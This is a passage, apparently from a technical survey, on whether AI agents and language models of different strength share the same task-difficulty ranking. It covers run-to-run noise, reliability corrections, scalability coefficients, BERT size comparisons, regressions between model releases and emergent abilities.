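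*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured single-run reliability by running each question 64 times. Reliability ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The lowest value was GPT-4o's on the hardest level, where it answered only 6.6% of questions correctly and its success rates hardly varied between questions. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the same questions correctly, with a reliability of 0.63. By the formula, GPT-4o would need about 21 runs per question on that level to reach a reliability of 0.9, whereas an agent with a single-run reliability of 0.77 would need three.

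*ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, shows this noise in three runs of the same agent. The agent solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once but only 7 in all three runs. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only 1 in all three. Someone who thought two of these runs came from different agents could have concluded that the agents specialised in different tasks.

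The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that errors of observation lower a correlation, and that collecting more observations does not correct this. Adding tasks to a benchmark therefore leaves the estimated correlation too low, though it makes the estimate more precise. That precision matters because with 84 tasks, the size of the Roblox benchmark, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.80, and the interval is wider if groups of similar tasks tend to have the same outcome.

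### Correcting for noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman derived a correction from the same reasoning. Since noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities, dividing by that factor recovers it:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of agent 1 × reliability of agent 2)

Suppose one agent has five runs per task and the other has twenty, and both have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their reliabilities are 0.71 and 0.91, and the square root of the product is 0.81. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.60 by 0.81 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.74. For single runs of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions, the expected observed correlation would be only 0.44 even if their true success rates were perfectly correlated.

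Dividing by such a small number also magnifies sampling error and can push the corrected value above 1. The correction's main assumption is that the agents' errors are independent. If an overloaded server makes both agents time out on the same tasks, the shared failures raise the correlation, and the correction then raises it further. This can happen in ordinary benchmark data because many evaluators count timeouts as wrong answers, as Mustahsan and colleagues do after 120 seconds.

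A researcher can estimate reliability without assuming any distribution of success rates. If an agent has twenty runs per task, the researcher can split each task's runs at random into two sets of ten, compute the task's success rate in each set, and correlate the two sets of rates across tasks. This gives a same-model baseline, the agent's correlation with itself. Averaging over many random splits makes the baseline more stable. If the halves correlate at r = 0.80, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.89 for all twenty runs.

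The comparison between two agents should use the same number of runs as the baseline. If, over ten runs, each agent correlates with itself at 0.80 and the two correlate with each other at 0.78, there is little sign that their rankings differ. A correlation of 0.50 between them would be good evidence that their success rates order the tasks differently.

What counts as the same agent depends on the question. Comparing two sets of runs from one trained model measures the randomness in its answers but not in its training. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) found that two copies of one architecture fine-tuned with different random seeds disagreed on about 8% of items. A claim about model size therefore needs a baseline that includes variation between training runs.

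An agent's settings can also affect its difficulty ranking. Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, at two sampling temperatures, which control how varied a model's answers are. Most of the noise came from differences between answers to the same question at the higher temperature, and from the choice of questions at the lower one. Lowering the temperature can thus make a ranking more repeatable, but that ranking may not hold at another setting.

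### Uniform jumps

Even without noise, a correlation does not show how much better one agent is than another. Suppose an old agent succeeds on five tasks at rates of 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and a new one at 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 95%. The Spearman and Pearson correlations are both 1, as they would be if the new agent had not improved at all. Neither coefficient changes when all of an agent's scores rise by the same amount, and the Spearman correlation stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores.

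A large uniform jump can lower the measured correlation. Take a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks at Rasch difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let an agent's ability rise from −2 to 2. Its average success rate rises from 19% to 81%, and the order of the tasks is unchanged. But the old agent's success rates differ mostly among the easy tasks and the new agent's mostly among the hard ones, so the Pearson correlation between their true rates is 0.79. With five runs per task, the expected correlation between their measured rates is 0.44, compared with 0.56 between two separate sets of runs by either agent.

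Correcting for noise raises the correlation from 0.44 to only 0.79, because the shape of the Rasch curves also lowers it. This shape makes the Pearson correlation fall as the gap in strength between two agents grows, even when every agent shares one difficulty ranking. Researchers who observe such a decline have to rule out this explanation before concluding that rankings change with strength.

### Category jumps

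A rank correlation often falls only slightly when one category jumps in the ranking. Suppose a benchmark has ten categories, and a new agent finds them hard in the same order as the old one, except that the hardest category is now the fifth easiest. That category moves five places and five others each move one, so the squared differences add up to 25 + 5 = 30. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 30/990, or 0.82. A reader would probably take this for close agreement, even though the old agent's hardest category is now in the easier half, as it might be if the new agent had gained a new ability.

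If the hardest of the ten categories becomes the easiest, it moves nine places and the other nine move one each. The squared differences add up to 90, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.45. The Kendall correlation is 0.78 in the first case and 0.60 in this more extreme one, where it falls less than the Spearman correlation does.

When single tasks are ranked, the effect of a jump in one category on the correlation depends on that category's share of the benchmark. If a share f of the tasks moves from the hardest end to the easiest and the other tasks keep their order, the Spearman correlation in a large benchmark is about 1 − 6f(1 − f). This is 0.46 for a category with 10% of the tasks and 0.88 for one with 2%. A jump in a small category can therefore be indistinguishable from the noise between two sets of runs by the same agent.

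A jump in one category can also leave the difficulty order unchanged. If the old agent's success rate is 2% in the hardest category and 50% in the next hardest, a new agent could reach 45% in the hardest, with no gain elsewhere, and the rank correlation would still be 1. The Pearson correlation would usually change, but it would not show which category had improved. To identify the category, researchers need the gain in each one reported alongside the coefficient.

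### Floors, ceilings and ties

A weak agent's results cannot rank its hardest tasks, which are the ones of most interest in a search for new abilities. Suppose it has different success rates on the four easiest of ten tasks and fails the other six every time. Those six are tied, and the usual convention gives each the average of the ranks they occupy, 7.5. Two stronger agents rank the first four tasks as the weak agent does and find the other six harder, but one puts those six in the order that human experts expect and the other puts them in the reverse order. Both have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the weak agent, because the weak agent's results don't distinguish between those six tasks.

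The Kendall correlation also depends on how ties are handled. In the same example, it is 0.67 if tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement, and 0.82 under a common variant that adjusts for ties. If an agent fails every task or solves every task, neither correlation is defined. Similarly, when a strong agent solves all the easy tasks, its results do not rank them.

Tasks that two agents both always fail can produce a high correlation even when the agents' success rates on the other tasks are unrelated. If both agents always fail the same half of a large benchmark, and their success rates on the other half are unrelated and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the Pearson correlation over the whole benchmark is 0.60 and the Spearman correlation is 0.86. Both correlations reflect only agreement about which tasks the agents always fail. On *ClawBench*, every model failed the same 68 of 153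 tasks, so a correlation between any two models would include this effect.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports two sessions in which an unchanged coding agent, based on the small model Gemma 4 E4B, attempted each of 128 tasks four times. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. Nguyen's estimate of run-to-run noise implies a correlation between the sessions of about 0.9 across all 128 tasks, but only 0.5 to 0.6 across the remaining 35. The overall correlation is high mostly because of the tasks whose results never varied, although differences between agents are most likely to show up on the other 35.

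It can take many runs to distinguish a true zero from a low success rate. As Nguyen points out, an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Two modified versions of the agent solved 7 of the 83 tasks at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. Nguyen does not conclude that the modifications made these tasks solvable, because the original agent might have produced the same few successes.

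Researchers could instead restrict the comparison to tasks that both agents sometimes solve. This removes the shared zeros, but choosing tasks from the same runs used to measure agreement distorts the result, because a task can enter or leave the selection by luck. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the runs to choose tasks and the other half to compute the correlation. The restricted correlation still provides no evidence about tasks that the weaker agent never solves. Comparing the agents on those requires a test with easier steps towards the same ability.

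### The range of tasks and the use of averages

Adding very easy and very hard tasks raises the correlation between almost any two agents. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take a person two seconds and the other half take eight hours. Both agents succeed 80% to 100% of the time on each short task and 0% to 20% of the time on each long one. Even if their success rates are uncorrelated within each half, the Pearson correlation over all tasks is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is 0.75. If the agents agreed only on which third of the tasks was easy, which medium and which hard, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.89.

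*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes the same effect in a measure of consistency between runs. Pooling raw scores from several tasks would make the measure higher than for any single task, because differences between the task averages would enter the calculation. The paper avoids this by subtracting each task's average before pooling. When comparing agents, one can similarly subtract the success rate expected from each task's known difficulty and correlate the remainders, as Kwa and colleagues did using human working time as the measure of difficulty. A positive correlation then means that the agents share sources of difficulty beyond the known one.

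The remainders left after subtracting known difficulty are noisier than the original scores. Suppose true differences between tasks make up 80% of the variance in an agent's measured success rates, and noise makes up the other 20%. If known difficulty accounts for 60% of the variance, the remaining 40% is half true differences and half noise. The remainders of two identical agents would then correlate at only 0.50, so the same-model baseline must also be computed from remainders.

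The measure of difficulty should also come from outside the comparison. Suppose a researcher tests five agents and subtracts their average score on each task from each agent's score. The remainders on each task then add up to zero, so even independent agents have an expected correlation of −0.25. With two agents, the correlation is always −1. Human working times avoid this problem, as do averages from a separate set of agents.

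Averaging tasks into categories is another common way to reduce noise, but it can hide differences in which tasks each agent finds hard. Suppose a mathematics category contains four tasks. The old agent always solves the first two and never the others, and the new agent does the opposite. Both average 50% in mathematics, so a correlation between category averages cannot show that they solve different tasks. Averaging repeated runs of each task reduces chance variation without hiding these differences.

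In one of Nguyen's experiments, a modified agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, compared with 97 for the original. It did better on 24 tasks, worse on 11 and the same on 93. Some of the 11 losses are surely due to luck, since each agent had only four runs per task, but a single average would have hidden all of them. Task categories are most useful for showing where a large gain occurred, after a comparison of individual tasks has shown whether those in the category changed in the same direction.

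### Scalability coefficients for agents

When each task is marked only right or wrong, an ordinary correlation can also be low even if the two agents' results fit a single difficulty ranking perfectly. Suppose a weak agent solves 20 of 100 tasks and a strong one solves 80, including all of the weak agent's 20. Their results form a perfect Guttman scale, yet the correlation between them is 0.25. That is the highest value possible with these totals, because the results must differ on at least 60 tasks.

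The psychologist Jane Loevinger's scalability coefficient H solves this problem for pairs of items by comparing their association with the largest one possible. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* defines H as the covariance between two items divided by the maximum covariance that their overall score distributions allow. For right-or-wrong marks, H also equals one minus the ratio of actual to expected Guttman errors, which is the definition that *A latent trait approach to measuring HIV/AIDS related stigma in healthcare professionals* uses. A Guttman error is a success on a harder item combined with a failure on an easier one.

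The coefficient H^T applies the same calculation to the rows of the score table, so that persons, or agents, take the place of items:

H^T = covariance of two agents' scores across tasks / largest covariance possible with the same scores

The covariance is largest when both agents' scores rank the tasks in the same order. For more than two agents, the numerator and denominator are sums over all pairs. In the example of 100 tasks, H^T is 1. If the strong agent had failed one of the 20 tasks the weak agent solved, and solved another task instead, there would be one error, compared with four expected by chance (100 × 0.2 × 0.2), and H^T would be 0.75. The ordinary correlation would be 0.19.

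H^T can also be computed from success rates. Agents A and B in the earlier table rank the six tasks in the same order, so their H^T is 1, while their Pearson correlation is 0.94. For B and C, H^T is 0.61. *Investigating an invariant item ordering for polytomously scored items* (2010) extends H^T to items scored on several levels, and an agent's number of successes in a fixed number of runs is such a score.

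Noise lowers H^T just as it lowers a correlation. Two identical agents with evenly spread success rates and one run per task have an expected H^T of 0.33, just above 0.3, the value below which users of Mokken's method usually reject a set of items as a scale. H^T also depends on how far apart the tasks are in difficulty, as Ligtvoet's example showed. The 2010 paper interprets H^T as the accuracy of an ordering only if an invariant ordering holds, and pairs it with a separate check for curves that cross.

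When there are many agents, researchers can group them by total score and compare the groups' difficulty rankings. *Invariant ordering of item-total regressions* (Tijmstra, Hessen and colleagues, 2011) proposes measuring the agreement among these rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Grouping reduces noise without merging tasks, but it averages over differences between agents of similar strength that specialise in different tasks. A low W would suggest that rankings change with strength, but agents within a group could still specialise even if W were high.

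Faulty tasks can look like a reversal in any of these measures. If a question's answer key is wrong, strong agents lose the mark for answering correctly, and weaker ones may gain it by mistake. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, look for such items by comparing the columns of the table in pairs. They measure how much of the variation in one item a steadily rising function of the other can explain, and give the result a negative sign if the two items are negatively related. Items with low averages across their pairs go to human reviewers first. In three AI benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, the method was consistently among the best at ranking known bad items ahead of good ones. Human review is important because a sound task on which strong agents really do worse would also receive a low score,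 and deleting it automatically would remove evidence against a shared ranking.

### How to read a high or low value

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High across a wide range of tasks | The agents broadly agree on which tasks are easy and which are hard | The size of any gain, and the order of tasks of similar difficulty |
| High after subtracting known difficulty | The agents share other sources of difficulty too | Jumps in small categories |
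| High, with many tasks that both agents always fail | The agents agree on which tasks are out of reach | The order of those tasks |
| High between category averages | The categories have a similar order | Reversals within a category |
| Low, and close to the same-model baseline | No detectable difference in ranking | Whether more runs would reveal one |
| Low, well below the baseline, for agents of similar strength | Specialisation, if the tasks are sound | Which tasks are responsible |
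| Low, well below the baseline, for agents of very different strength | Gains of different sizes on different tasks | Whether the order changed, which requires H^T and a check for crossing curves |

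## Small and large models of one family compared item by item

Repeated runs can show that two agents' difficulty rankings differ, but not why. Released agents differ in training data and methods as well as in strength, and any of these could change the ranking. Researchers can isolate the effect of size by training small and large models with the same data and methods, then comparing them on each item. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2021 with models that are tiny by current standards, and nobody appears to have done it as carefully since.

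### Five sizes of BERT

They used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, in five sizes from Mini (4 layers) to Large (24 layers). Developers pretrain such a model on general text and then fine-tune it on labelled examples of one task. Both stages involve chance, through the starting weights and the order of the data, so the researchers pretrained each size ten times and fine-tuned each result five times. This gave them 50 models of each size for each of three datasets. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in SST-2, whether a sentence is positive or negative.

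When one fine-tuned model of each size is compared on MNLI, Large gets 4.5% of items wrong that Base, the second-largest size, gets right, but most of these apparent losses could be luck. Large does better on another 7%, so the two models disagree on 11.5% of items. Two Base models disagree on nearly 11% if their pretraining seeds differ, and on the 8% mentioned earlier if only their fine-tuning seeds differ.

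To measure how many losses luck would produce, the researchers formed two mixed groups, each with five of the ten small pretrained models and five of the ten large ones. Both groups have the same expected accuracy on every item, so any difference between them is chance. The researchers then measured the share of items on which accuracy fell by at least a chosen threshold, first from the small models to the large ones and then from one mixed group to the other. They proved that, on average, the first share minus the second is no higher than the true share of items on which the large model is worse. If the large model is truly at least as good on an item, a fall that big is no more likely in the real comparison than between the mixed groups, so any excess must come from items on which it is truly worse.

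Accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points from Mini to Large on 4.22% of MNLI items, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups. Large is therefore worse than Mini on at least about 3.9% of items, even though its overall accuracy is about 10 points higher. Picking the most favourable threshold may inflate this figure by up to a tenth. Across the three datasets, the minimum share of items on which Large is worse ranges from 1% to 4%.

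A looser calculation, which treats all 50 models of a size as independent, gives higher minimums, but these are probably somewhat too high because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share its peculiarities.

| Dataset | Accuracy of Mini | Accuracy of Large | Items on which Large is better, at least | Items on which Large is worse, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 74.3% | 83.8% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
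| QQP | 87.3% | 91.0% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 94.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% |

On 0.9% of MNLI items, the share of models answering correctly fell by 90 points or more from Mini to Large, which moved these items from the easy end of the difficulty ranking to the hard end. These items alone would lower a Spearman correlation only from 1 to about 0.94. Counting only the items on which accuracy fell also misses any pair that changed order while the larger model improved on both.

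### Wrong labels and crossing curves

The researchers checked whether wrong labels explained the losses. The first author read 100 items per dataset without knowing which came from the group with falls of 90 points or more. On MNLI, 66% of the labels in that group were correct, compared with 86% among other items. In the same group, 17% were debatable and 9% were wrong, compared with 5% each among the others. Faulty labels therefore explain some of the losses, but there were still more losses on correctly labelled items than chance would produce. The second author repeated the check and reached the same conclusion. The researchers could not find a pattern in these items by reading them.

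They also asked whether an item that improves from Mini to Medium tends to improve again from Medium to Large. An item that Medium always gets right has no room to improve further, which distorts the correlation between the two gains, so they compared only items on which Medium had similar accuracy. The correlation was then positive in every group on MNLI, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33, whereas it was zero across all items together. For three sizes closer together, the correlation within groups was higher, up to 0.40.

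If Medium does equally well on two items, the one with the larger gain from Mini to Medium must have been harder for Mini. The positive correlation means that this item also tends to be easier for Large, so the two items tend to swap places in the difficulty ranking between Mini and Large. A single underlying ability could produce these swaps if the item curves cross, but it could not produce the outright losses.

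### The order in which networks learn

Other experiments help explain why such exceptions are few. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained dozens of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over the course of training, so images that networks learn early score high. The scores from two sets of ResNet-50 networks correlated at 0.99. The correlation was still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much weaker design that gets 45% of images wrong, while ResNet-50 gets 24% wrong. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn and then learned others.

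The common order seems to depend on the combination of neural networks and natural data. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers instead of using a neural network, learned another image dataset in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with the networks' order. Hacohen and colleagues also found no common order among the networks when they gave the images random labels or used some artificial datasets.

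Some of the agreement comes from images that every network gets right or every network gets wrong. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found that all the networks tested classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. Pronounced differences between networks appeared only after both groups were removed.

Language models also learn kinds of task in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training and recorded when each first reached a fixed accuracy on 91 simple tasks. Copying came first, while multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning came late. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which probably raises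 the correlation. The orders were also no longer consistent when the threshold was a set fraction of each model's own best accuracy instead of a fixed accuracy. The agreement may therefore reflect which tasks the models end up doing well as much as when they learn them.

### Whole tasks on which larger models do worse

The BERT losses were scattered items without an obvious theme. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find whole tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that 11 of 99 submissions won prizes. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the labels they sampled from each winning task, so wrong labels do not explain why larger models did worse.

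In one task, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copy the mistake, but larger ones correct it more often. In another, the prompt redefines a familiar symbol, such as by setting π to 462, and larger models are more likely to keep using the usual meaning. McKenzie and colleagues attribute both failures to larger models relying more on what they learned in training. They attribute the other failures to imitation of bad reasoning in the training text, misleading examples in the prompt, or an easier task that a model can confuse with the real one. The contest shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are, because entrants searched for them.

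Several of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell throughout on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. When the prompt included one worked example, the trends on the four tasks with falling performance became U-shaped or flat.

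Wei and colleagues speculate that small models score near chance because they can do neither the real task nor an easier one that could be confused with it. On this account, medium-sized models do the easier task and score worse, while large models learn to ignore it. If so, ranking tasks by medium-sized models' scores would make these tasks seem harder than ranking them by small models' scores. The improvement from medium-sized to large models could also look like an ability that only larger models have. On several tasks, however, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest.

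Performance can also improve with model size and then decline, as it did on a task that tests whether models ignore instructions inserted into their input. An upward or downward trend across small models is therefore weak evidence of how larger ones will perform.

### Current models of different sizes

Replications of the BERT study on current language models are lacking, probably because they would need so much compute. Pretraining all 50 BERT models took about 3,840 hours on specialised hardware, and much larger models would take far more. A smaller study would still be useful, since Zhong and colleagues needed only two pretrained models of each size to detect that Large did worse than Mini on at least 1.9% of MNLI items.

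Developers usually release one model of each size, and the larger model does not always score higher. On the university-level problems in *Physics* (2025), the largest model beats the smallest in all five families tested, by 60 points for Qwen3.5. In *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise distortions in images, the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scores 51.8% and the one with 4 billion scores 56.1%. When both are set to reason before answering, however, the larger model leads by 55.0% to 53.1%.

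*ARBOR* (2026) compares the reasoning errors of three sizes of Qwen3 on the same questions. The larger models made fewer repetition errors and took fewer unsupported single steps. Errors in judging or committing to a whole line of reasoning were no less common in the larger models, and some of these errors are associated with wrong answers. Each model was run only once on each question, so the comparison is better evidence about kinds of error than about particular items.

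### Items lost between releases

There is more evidence on successive releases, though releases differ in data and training methods as well as size. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows what share of the old version's correct answers became wrong in the new version on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects.

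| Update | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 2.6% | 5.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 8.1% | 20.0% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 23.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 4.2% | 6.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 4.9% | 17.7% | 24.7% |

Overall accuracy rose in every case except Llama's on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 0.6 points. But each model answered each question only once, so the losses include luck. On multiple-choice tests, they also include lucky guesses by the old version that the new one failed to repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate this effect by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random. The expected share of all items lost through guessing is then

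(1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

The first part is the share of items that the old version guessed correctly, and the second approximates the chance that the new version misses them. Qwen 2.5 and 3 score 41.5% and 43.6% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing would account for losses on 3.7% of all items. Actual losses were 12.2%, which leaves about 8.5% that guessing doesn't explain. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the same update led to losses on 13.6% of items, and guessing alone would account for about 14%.

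Repeated runs give better evidence. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) ran the same two Qwen versions ten times on each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro items. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 306 items counted as better and 254 as worse. The criterion is lenient: a change of two runs in ten is enough, and luck would produce that about half the time on an item with a 50% success rate. But the published averages imply that success rates on the items counted as worse fell by roughly 74 percentage points on average, far more than luck could explain.

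In a permutation test in the same paper, the 254 losses fall short of the cut-off of 299, but this appears to reveal little about whether they were noise. The cut-off is about what one would get by giving each of the 560 changes a random direction, so the test appears to show only that losses were not unusually numerous compared with gains. Cacioli also compared Llama 3 and 3.1, but the paper gives both 45% and 62% as the share of items that changed, among those where change was detectable.

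Across 431 items, the changes in difficulty from the small to the large model correlated at only 0.11 between the two families. If items became harder because models grew stronger, the same items should have become harder in both. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and Qwen 3 in law, which looks more like specialisation from each developer's training than a ranking that changes with strength.

Newer commercial models can also get items wrong that older ones got right, at least on one narrow task. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), models graded how relevant a passage is to a search query. On one dataset, exact agreement with human grades fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini. With a different prompting method, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A new model may therefore score lower under a fixed prompt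 only because it does the task differently.

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or reasoning model, can also change which items a model solves, even though its size stays the same. Harmon and colleagues compared models before and after this stage on 12 benchmarks. Losses were mostly low to moderate and tended to be highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while the largest gains were in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally lost less. Some losses occurred because the model didn't present its answer properly. For example, a model trained for programming answered a question about US presidents and then added code.

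Comparing a small and a large released model therefore mixes the effects of size and post-training, because post-training also varies with size. The BERT experiment avoids this problem, so it gives good evidence that size alone produces a few real exceptions to a shared difficulty ranking. It cannot show how large the exceptions are among current agents, whose developers use different data, post-training and software.

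## Scaling curves and abilities that appear only in larger models

Zhong and colleagues looked for items that small models get right and larger ones get wrong. Researchers have paid much more attention to the opposite exception, tasks that small models cannot do at all and larger ones can. These tasks are hard to identify from small models' results, because small models also fail every other task that is too hard for them. In 2022 a large collaboration released BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, many of which seemed beyond the models of the time. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) quotes its aim as probing large language models and extrapolating their future capabilities.

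### Two measures of a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots the score on a task against model size, or against the amount of computation (compute) used to train the model. BIG-bench summarised the shape of each curve with two numbers. *Linearity* measures how reliably the score improves with size. *Breakthroughness* measures how much success depends on the model exceeding some critical size.

Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the scores of one family's models, from the smallest model to the largest. The overall improvement I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger of those two models. The two measures are then

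linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Linearity and breakthroughness both divide the improvement by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes. Linearity bases that typical step on a mean, while breakthroughness bases it on a median. One very large step raises the mean but not the median, so a curve with such a step has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

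| Scores of four models, smallest to largest | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 34, 62, 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 5, 6, 7, 90 | 1.8 | 85 |

The middle row is an example from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. Breakthroughness depends heavily on tiny score differences between the small models. If the two small gains in the last row were 2 points each instead of 1, breakthroughness would fall from 85 to 42.5, and on a task with a few hundred questions, a 1-point difference could easily be noise.

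### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave such breakthroughs their usual name, emergent abilities, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a scaling curve, performance stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted the rise.

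One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes, which took up to about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and proposed trying a different one. But the problem was scale. The largest version of Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design but had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, scored above chance.

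Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves.

| Shape of the curve in 2022 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 |
| Near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model | 25 |
| Near chance until one of the PaLM models | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
| Other, such as too noisy or unrelated to size | 40 |

Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Size was also not the only cause, since on 14 tasks PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although both used more training compute. They suggest that PaLM's training data or design may explain this. If so, results on these tasks reflect specialisation between model families as well as strength.

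The tasks that no model could do in 2022 included Python programming and multi-step arithmetic. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 93.7% on code generation and 96.4% on GSM8K. These tests differ from the 2022 ones, and developers had changed their training methods as well as model size, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size.

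A change in one underlying skill can also make many abilities emerge together. Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks and found almost no emergent abilities when the prompt contained no worked examples. They concluded, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that the apparent abilities came from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If larger models learn better from examples in a prompt, performance may improve at once on every task that depends on this skill.

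### When an unlock changes the difficulty ranking

Success on a task can stay flat and then rise steeply with scale while the difficulty ranking stays the same. In the Rasch model, success on every task rises from 12% to 88% over four units of ability, but the rise starts at a higher ability for harder tasks. Each task would look emergent, and easier tasks would emerge first. GPT-3 followed this pattern in arithmetic, with three-digit addition and subtraction emerging at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion.

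If tasks rank the same in difficulty for small and large models, the next tasks that larger models solve will be the unsolved tasks on which smaller models already succeed most often. For example, if a small model solves one task in 2% of its runs and another in 0.1%, larger models should learn to solve the first task sooner. But both rates look like zero on an ordinary benchmark, and even with 100 runs, the small model has a 13% chance of never solving the first task. PassUntil, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures very low success rates by sampling answers until one passes. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), this makes the chance of solving an individual problem predictable from small models.

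A true unlock changes the expected difficulty ranking of tasks. Suppose three models of increasing size solve task X in 10%, 15% and 25% of runs, and task Y in 1%, 2% and 80%. Y is harder than X for the first two models but much easier for the third, so anyone who relied on the smaller models' ranking would have expected models to solve X reliably first. Y may need a separate ability, or both tasks may depend on the same ability, with Y's success rate rising more steeply as that ability improves and so overtaking X's.

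For current agents, the kind of gain a new model makes also matters. McFadyen and colleagues separate reach (whether a model can solve a task at all), reliability (how often it does) and efficiency (how many tokens, or fragments of text, its successful runs use). They then estimate whether the gain in each from one generation to the next depends on the task's difficulty. For this estimate, they measure difficulty without the results of the model in question, but a task that only one model solves still counts as one of the hardest.

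### Are the jumps an effect of scoring?

Many tasks give credit only if every part of the answer is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this rule can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. They start from the observation that a model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gives to the correct next token, falls smoothly with size. If N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants with α below zero, then

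loss per token = (N/c)^α

p = e^(−loss)

accuracy on an answer of L tokens ≈ p^L

Here p is the chance of getting one token right. The last line assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. The researchers admit this is not true but treat it as a workable approximation.

Suppose three models get each step of a task right with probability 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. The table shows how they do on a 20-step task and, for comparison, on a shorter task and an invented one-step question.

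| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps correct | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| All 5 steps correct | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| All 20 steps correct | 1% | 12% | 82% |
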